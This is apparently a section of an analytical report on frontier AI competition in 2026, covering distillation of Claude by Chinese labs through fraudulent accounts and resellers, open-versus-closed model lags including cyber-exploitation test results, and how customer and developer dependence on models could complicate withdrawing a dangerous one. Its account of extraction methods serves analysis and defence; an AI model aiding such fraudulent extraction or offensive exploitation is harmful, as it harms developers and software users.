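Distillation differs from the other channels because it transfers some of the ability itself. The follower sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning, invent practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Distillation originally meant, more strictly, training on the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible next word, but outsiders usually see only the finished text.

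Distilling a model doesn't take a great deal of text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), to distill its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. The distilled models scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion, the smallest size. So a follower can't make its copy very small without losing much of the original's ability.

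Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. The size of the saving matters because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch admits that the evidence is patchy, and some of it comes from companies distilling their own models. The follower also needs a decent model to start from and its own system for reinforcement learning, because a model trained only to imitate answers tends not to reason well across many kinds of task.

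#### Anthropic's accusations

The most detailed public account of distillation by rivals comes from Anthropic, which says it was a victim. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the developers bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

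| Accused company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

MiniMax collected almost ninety times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. Epoch cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could noticeably improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distill R1. They might have helped with a narrow task such as marking answers, but they can't account for much of a frontier model's ability.

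Anthropic caught the MiniMax operation while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is right, a distiller can start copying a model within a day of its release, and the rest of the delay comes from training and testing.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. But it published only totals and an approximate sample prompt, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation explains a significant part of the progress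 that people cite as evidence that the limits don't work.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it had named seven Chinese labs. A secondhand summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. Also in September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same American developers. More importantly, none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse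 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) describes the dispute over distillation as a long-running argument about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. The false accounts are a clearer offence than the training itself, because developers routinely distill their own models, and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

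A leader can slow distillation, but probably can't stop it. Anthropic now checks certain kinds of account more strictly, looks for coordinated traffic and shares warning signs with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. None of this helps against someone who buys conversation logs from legitimate Claude users, a route Tom's Hardware describes as hard to close. The remaining option is to withhold the model from the general public, which would mean giving up most of the income.

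### ChatGPT and its rivals, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot the next day, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

Neither company built its model in response. Google had announced LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in May 2021, and had been letting small numbers of people try it since August 2022. Microsoft had been an investor in OpenAI since 2019, and the new Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. Microsoft was a partner with early access, so "copying" doesn't really describe what it did.

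ChatGPT changed Google's decision about releasing a chatbot. Google had a working one but had kept it from the public, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. Within weeks of ChatGPT's success, Google's managers were treating it as an emergency, and less than four months later anyone in two countries could join a waiting list for Bard. Google also copied the form of the product, a plain text box open to the public. OpenAI had already been selling software developers access to similar models for more than two years, which had drawn far less attention.

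Companies that already had a model responded to ChatGPT fastest, and those without one took much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML programming tests, finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4.

### From o1 to R1, 2024–2025

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. It was the first prominent reasoning model, meaning one that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, and published the weights and a description of the method. Several other labs also released reasoning models within months of o1.

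o1 is a better example of copying than ChatGPT because it showed rivals an approach that many of them had not yet got to work. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which made the model harder to distill, and didn't publish the training method. But everyone could see that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, and that answers improved as the model spent longer on them.

DeepSeek already had much of the rest. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024 after a separate development effort. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If that figure is about right, R1 needed about a tenth of the computing power.

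OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers denied the central charge when they published R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, telling reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said its base model was trained on a large part of the web, which by then contained plenty of AI-written text. Both sides may be partly right, since some OpenAI output almost certainly ended up in DeepSeek's training data. But DeepSeek can't have used OpenAI's answers to copy reasoning that OpenAI never displayed, so it must have developed at least that part another way.

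The four-month lead time is also imprecise. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true head start longer. But Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a well-equipped lab needed only to hear that the method was possible, and it spent the months before its own release on other work.

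R1 shook investors badly, and Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, put the loss in market value at $589 billion. R1's practical importance is less certain. It still fell short on WeirdML, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with the open models of summer 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider good enough for many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. On that view, copying o1 well enough to impress on benchmarks took four months, and producing a model that businesses would pay to use took another year and a half.

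### Cyber models after Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to chosen users, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, counts them among the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing in 2023. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

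OpenAI can't have copied Mythos in that time, and very few people outside Anthropic could have obtained enough of its output to try. Both companies were already building models with these abilities. If OpenAI reacted at all, it probably changed how it packaged and restricted its own model. By June a specialised product, GPT 5.5 Cyber, was on the market alongside Mythos. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) names the two together as the systems that open models might soon match.

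Open-weight developers have followed more slowly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the best open model at cyber tasks but still significantly weaker than the best closed American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came next. AISI and CAISI tested it together, with the safeguards on the American models switched off to show what they could do at most. The results appear in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

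| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest publicly available closed model did so six or seven times out of ten.

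Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why K3 does so much worse on cyber tasks than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so Claude's answers would have contained few examples to train on. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on cyber skills, or the hardest tasks may need more computing power than it had. In either case, limiting access to Mythos would have hindered a company trying to distill it but done almost nothing to slow OpenAI.

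### How long the lag is

Most measurements compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI calculates the lag like this:

1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it takes the open model with the highest index score so far.
2. It then looks back through the models that held the overall record, and finds the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open model.
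3. To decide what counts as significantly better, it redraws its set of benchmark results at random many times and recalculates both scores. The open model has caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these redraws.
4. The lag for that day is the time since the date in step 2, and the published figure is the average over all the days.

The resulting lag is four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months and about 7 points. The 5 percent rule favors open models, since one that loses nineteen comparisons out of twenty still counts as level. If an open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so under the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months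 behind at release.

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding closed models that perform about as well on its own cyber tasks. The tests include 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and longer simulated attacks on networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, though AISI has fewer of these tests and considers them weaker evidence. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

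| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | Jan 2023–Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | Jan–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | Models released Jan–Sep 2025 | 6–10 months |
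| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

Newer figures are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which the best open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber index. It also lists a September result showing a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. There is no clear trend in the gap, because AISI and Epoch use different tests and a new model from one company can move the figure by a couple of months.

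The leading closed developers overtake each other much faster. Epoch counted 17 changes at the top of its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Some of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on February 19, 2026 with a score of 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later with 157.7, but the uncertainty in each score covers about ten points. Seven weeks is also too short for a rival to see a model, copy it and train a replacement. These developers are working in parallel, and many releases that look like responses were coming anyway.

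### Why the real gap may be larger

Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public, than on public ones. This is probably because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Distillation can have a similar effect, because a follower chooses which abilities to copy and will naturally choose those that customers and reviewers test. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but failed to gain full control in any of the 41 browser tasks.

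These measurements also cover only the frontier models that developers let others test. A model that a company keeps for itself or a few customers often has too few public results to receive a score. When leading developers hold back more of their models, the measured lag shrinks even if rivals haven't caught up.

scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the usual figure gives the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. A developer deciding whether to release a new model wants a forecast of how long rivals will take to match it. The two can differ a lot after a sudden advance. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable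 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long it will take to close that gap. AISI likewise warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A follower also doesn't have to reach the frontier to matter. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' own prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker model. Many customers and some criminals would accept last winter's level of ability at that price. In a study that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about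 $1,000.

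## How customers, and the developers themselves, come to depend on released models

Businesses can choose from several comparable models, and many have built on one or more of them. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

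A customer depends on a model more the more it would lose without it. That loss depends on what the customer has built around the model and what it could use instead. Spending is a poor measure of dependence. A bank could spend millions on a chatbot that its customers ignore and lose little by switching it off, while a two-person company might have built its only product on a model that costs it $200 a month.

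### How dependence builds up

Suppose an insurance company starts using a hosted model to read claims and draft replies. Over a year or so, it might go through these steps:

1. Programmers connect the company's software to the model through the developer's API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another. At this point the company could still leave at almost no cost.
2. The programmers write prompts (here, the standing instructions that go to the model with every claim), see where the model goes wrong and reword them. They collect a few hundred old claims to use as tests. Many of the prompts now contain fixes for the weaknesses of this particular model.
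3. The security and legal departments check the supplier, then let the model read customer records and approve small payments.
4. Some of the people who used to read claims move to other work or leave. The rest check the model's drafts, and new recruits never learn to handle a claim from beginning to end.
5. The company promises its customers a reply within the hour and lowers its prices, since a claim now costs less to process.

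Nobody at the company ever has to decide that it should depend on AI. How much it would have to redo varies enormously with what it loses:

| What the company has built | If the model's version changes | If it loses the supplier | If it can't use any such model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Change a setting | New contract, account and software connection | Rebuild the old process |
| Prompts and tests | Run the tests again, reword some prompts | Run the tests again, reword many prompts | Write instructions for people |
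| Data and permissions | Usually nothing | Move stored files, repeat the security and legal checks | Give staff access again |
| Staff | Get used to small differences | Learn a new tool | Hire and train people to read claims |
| Promises to customers | Check that speed and quality hold up | Check that customers' contracts allow the new supplier | Longer waits, higher prices or no service |

Moving to a new version from the same supplier takes the least work, but the supplier can also change how a model behaves when the customer has changed nothing. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, complains that Claude Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks, and its writer went back to Opus 4.5. In March 2026 Anthropic also lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, announced this only in a notice inside the product, and kept the lower setting until April 7. One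 annoyed customer's account is weak evidence about the quality of the models, but a business that relied on the old behaviour would have had to notice the change and work around it.

Moving to a new supplier costs more, but the company pays only once. Say the insurer pays $50,000 a month for its model, a rival would do the same work for $40,000, and the move would take $30,000 worth of staff time. The move pays for itself after three months. If the present supplier is likely to match the offer sooner than that, the insurer does better to stay, even though the rival is cheaper today. The insurer could also connect through a gateway, a service that passes each request to whichever model the customer picks. If that cuts the cost of moving to $5,000, the move pays for itself in two weeks.

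If the insurer gives up the technology altogether, and the model does the work of twenty people who would each cost $8,000 a month, it has to recruit those people and pay $160,000 a month instead of $50,000. A gateway doesn't help with this, and may make it worse, because a company that can replace its supplier in an afternoon has less reason to keep staff who can do the work by hand.

Competition among suppliers could make customers less dependent on any one model but more dependent on frontier AI in general. The evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second.

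### How firmly customers stay with one model

Customers move to new versions within months. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its October 2026 prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Growth explains part of this, since new customers start with the newest model. But if many businesses had depended closely on one version, they would have kept paying for it, and older models would have kept a larger share of revenue.

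Customers can also switch suppliers quickly. On Vercel, a platform whose gateway routes requests to many models, open models processed 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. Customers seem to have moved large amounts of simple work to cheap models and left the work they would pay most for where it was. Vercel's users are hardly typical, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. The figures show how fast customers can move once they have prepared for it, but they are weak evidence of how fast others could, such as a bank with a three-year contract.

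Suppliers are also cutting prices as if their customers might leave. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. Arthur's model of lock-in left out owners who can cut prices to win customers, as these suppliers clearly do.

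In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) found that the forces that had helped a few companies dominate search and social media were weak in generative AI. A social network becomes more useful as other people join, but one company's use of a language model does little for other companies that use it. Search engines improve by learning from their users' clicks, but developers find it harder to improve a language model from its conversations. Good models cost money to run and aren't free to users, so a newcomer can compete on price. Asoni and colleagues also surveyed business leaders and found firms using several suppliers at once, probably because experience with earlier technologies had made them fear lock-in.

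Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. They disclose this, and their reasoning is easy to check. A bigger problem is that the paper dates from June 2025, before businesses gave agents so much to do. Asoni and colleagues warned that lock-in could return as companies feed more of their own data into these products, and there are signs of this. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, points out that documents, slides and whole projects are now stored inside the AI tools. He expects moving them to become a real problem within one to two years. Developers are also pressing customers to sign contracts that last several years.

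A poll by Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, seems to contradict this. Zapier asked 500 US executives what would happen if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, and 47 percent said their company would stop functioning properly. And 27 percent said they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations, which is hard to take literally. Zapier has an interest in the subject, and the executives were only guessing what a shutdown would do.

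Still, the answer may be roughly right for the first few days. The question allows no time to switch, and the table above shows that changing suppliers involves contracts, security checks and a lot of testing. Karstens makes the same point about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which teams with an alternative ready barely noticed while others scrambled. A company can be helpless without its supplier on the first morning and still replace it by the end of the quarter. Whether that dependence is shallow depends on how much damage a few bad days can do, which could be a lot for a hospital or a payments company.

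### Whether businesses could go without AI

Existing customers are buying far more than they used to. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900, counting those who cut back or left. OpenAI found that individual users send about 50 percent more each day six months after opening an account than in the first month, and try twice as many kinds of task, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. OpenAI's figures would be too high if they left out people who had stopped using its products. Both companies also want investors to believe that use is growing, but Anthropic's ninefold increase is too large to be explained by presentation.

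Other evidence suggests that companies could do without much of this use. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A company that saved so little could probably return to working without AI fairly easily, although cost savings don't include revenue from new products that AI makes possible.

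Some large companies have already cut back on AI. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI as much as possible, spent its whole annual AI budget in four months and then capped what each user could spend. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks, and complained in particular about non-engineers using it to turn PDFs into slides. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports both cases. Neither company gave AI up, though. Each cut the use it valued least, and the programmers, whose work has probably changed most, kept their tools.

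The second half of the claim therefore has some support, mainly from the growth in spending. But suppliers' revenue figures don't show how well a company would manage after a month without any model, because that depends on whether it still has people who know how to do the work.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up for their agents

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The survey covered 101 research staff, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

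These are large numbers for a laboratory that is always short of computing power, but they are self-reported and nobody had to go through with the trade. The respondents work for a company that sells the agents and are among their keenest users. Their answers also depend on whether they imagined going back to last year's agents, which would reflect the value of the latest model, or writing all the code by hand, which would reflect the value of the technology as a whole.

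The researchers' use of agents partly supports the answers. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000. The October median comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. But the researchers don't pay these bills, so the sums are better evidence of how much they use the agents than of how much they would miss them.

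The agents are far from able to replace their users. Between March and October, their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent, though OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers in safety and in the later stages of training said that people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Without agents, OpenAI's research would slow down a good deal but continue.

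The option of using people instead of agents is already shrinking, however. Traffic has fallen in an internal OpenAI channel where researchers asked colleagues for technical help, as agents take over the debugging, and one team has closed its support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. At the beginning of 2026 the median researcher hardly used agents. The people who did the work by hand then can presumably still do it, so OpenAI could go back, with some loss. In five years it may employ many researchers who have never worked without agents.

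This dependence gives a developer another reason to hesitate over a safety decision. If OpenAI had to switch off its strongest model because of a dangerous fault, it would interrupt its own research as well as its customers' work, and the people investigating the fault might lose tools they were using.

### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

A dispute over the coding program Cursor shows what happens when a supplier decides to withdraw. Programmers use Cursor to write software with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as some of Cursor's own. In June 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026).

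On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the last day. Those eleven weeks were the longest notice the contract provided for. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It accused the social network X, for example, of breaching its contract with OpenAI after Musk took over. Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had until November 12, but wouldn't get any new ones.

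The loss would have been small for many users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, put OpenAI's share of the program's model traffic at around 5 percent. He had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor did offer many other models. Users who preferred OpenAI's could install its coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor, or buy access from OpenAI directly and enter the key in Cursor's settings. The key would have restored the chat and agent functions, but not autocomplete, background agents, scheduled automations or Cursor's command-line version. Anyone whose routine relied on those functions would have had to rebuild it with another model.

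OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It first extended Cursor's access beyond November 12, then on December 2 announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Under the agreement, Cursor, by then called Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard (2026).

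It isn't clear why OpenAI changed its mind. The protection for outputs suggests that OpenAI had worried about distillation, since SpaceX trains competing models and could have trained them on answers that came through Cursor. If so, better contract terms may have solved the problem. But OpenAI also competes with Cursor through Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the withdrawal as using model access as a weapon against a rival. Another possibility is that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it gave notice in August to keep the right to leave while it negotiated. SpaceX may also have offered more money.

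OpenAI's stated concern was the customer's conduct, so the case differs from withdrawing a model because it is dangerous. It still shows that a supplier of hosted models can end a relationship with a large customer in less than three months and restore it just as easily. We can learn very little from it about the damage a real cutoff would do, because no Cursor user experienced one. Cursor's users would not have lost the technology either, since they could have written their code with Claude the next morning.

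### Revenue and computing contracts

Developers also depend on their released models, because income from them funds the rest of their work. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed because it had to publish a prospectus, dated October 26, 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half.

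Anthropic could lose much of its revenue at short notice. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Some large ones have promised to spend a minimum, but others can cut back whenever they like. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that two customers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, each accounted for 12 percent of its revenue in 2025, and that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contract.

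The five largest customers' share of revenue has since fallen, from about 36 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 21 percent in the third. A developer that depends less on any one customer may find it easier to refuse a large one that presses it to keep a risky model in service. But the growth in customers also means that many more businesses would suffer if the model were withdrawn.

Amazon and Google sold 47 percent of Anthropic's output in 2025 through their cloud services and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. They have also invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent it computing power, although they compete with it. If Anthropic withdrew Claude for any length of time, they would lose commission, and their shares in the company would probably be worth less.

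Anthropic's largest obligations are its contracts for computing power. The Indian Express gives these details from the prospectus:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Largely due whatever Anthropic uses |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Largely due whatever Anthropic uses |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Largely due whatever Anthropic uses |
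| SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

The minimum payments to the first three come to $269.4 billion. The New York Times puts all of Anthropic's agreements at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional and the company may spend less. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion in firm commitments, or almost 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. That comparison overstates the burden, because the commitments equal about six years of sales at the third-quarter pace and the big cloud contracts run for seven to ten years. Anthropic can afford its commitments if customers keep buying at the current rate.

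Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether it withdraws a model or not, so they aren't in themselves a reason to keep selling it or to withdraw it. But they do remove a saving that Anthropic would otherwise make by suspending sales. In the first half of 2026, computing cost Anthropic 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. If it paid only for what it used, each dollar of sales lost in a suspension would save it up to 55 cents in computing. Under a contract with a fixed minimum, it loses the sale and still pays for the idle chips. The loss is smaller if Anthropic can use the chips for training or for other models, which is quite likely, since thezvi expects it to need even more computing power than it has ordered.

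Anthropic also has large reserves, with $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. At the third quarter's rate, a month without sales would cost it $5.6 billion in revenue, or about 4 percent of those reserves. Its bills are rising quickly, and it will owe SpaceXAI alone $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects this in December. Even so, it could easily survive a suspension of a few weeks. Permanently losing customers to competitors would be far more serious, and cash reserves would not prevent that.

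OpenAI is committing itself further by building hardware. It has designed its first chip, Jalapeño, to run finished models, and plans to start installing it by the end of 2026 alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. OpenAI says that in tests on three public models, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with. A chip made for one kind of work is cheaper to run as long as there is plenty of that work, but harder to repurpose if demand falls. Collingridge warned about this sort of specialised, expensive equipment. But the chip runs many models, so it ties OpenAI to the technology much more than to any particular release.

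### What safety measures cost a developer

Since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, it needs a steady supply of new ones. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. The company also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones. A prospectus has to list the risks a company faces, partly to protect it from lawsuits, so this warning doesn't prove that safety measures have slowed Anthropic much so far.

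Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would cost it money. Because the rules include commercial terms as well as limits on harmful use, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two, only part of this revenue can count as a cost of safety.

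The financial cost of delays is harder to estimate. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect it from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Leads at the frontier are short, so this could be a real loss. But Amodei was defending his company's record, and he didn't put a figure on the lost sales.

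### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The new shareholders have little formal power over safety decisions. The seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission can appoint most of the board. Shareholders who dislike a delayed release can't vote the management out, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and leaves employees who own shares poorer.

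An early test of how investors react to a delay came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). The shares rose by about 7 percent that morning. Tech Trenches takes this to mean that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but the newsletter also notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October that Anthropic had delayed the training of a model, so much of the announcement may not have been new to them. They might react very differently if Anthropic switched off a product that was bringing in billions.

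OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing this year "ill-advised". Until then, OpenAI can delay a model without risking an immediate fall in its share price, although its private investors also expect a return.

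## What cannot be recalled: published weights and known methods

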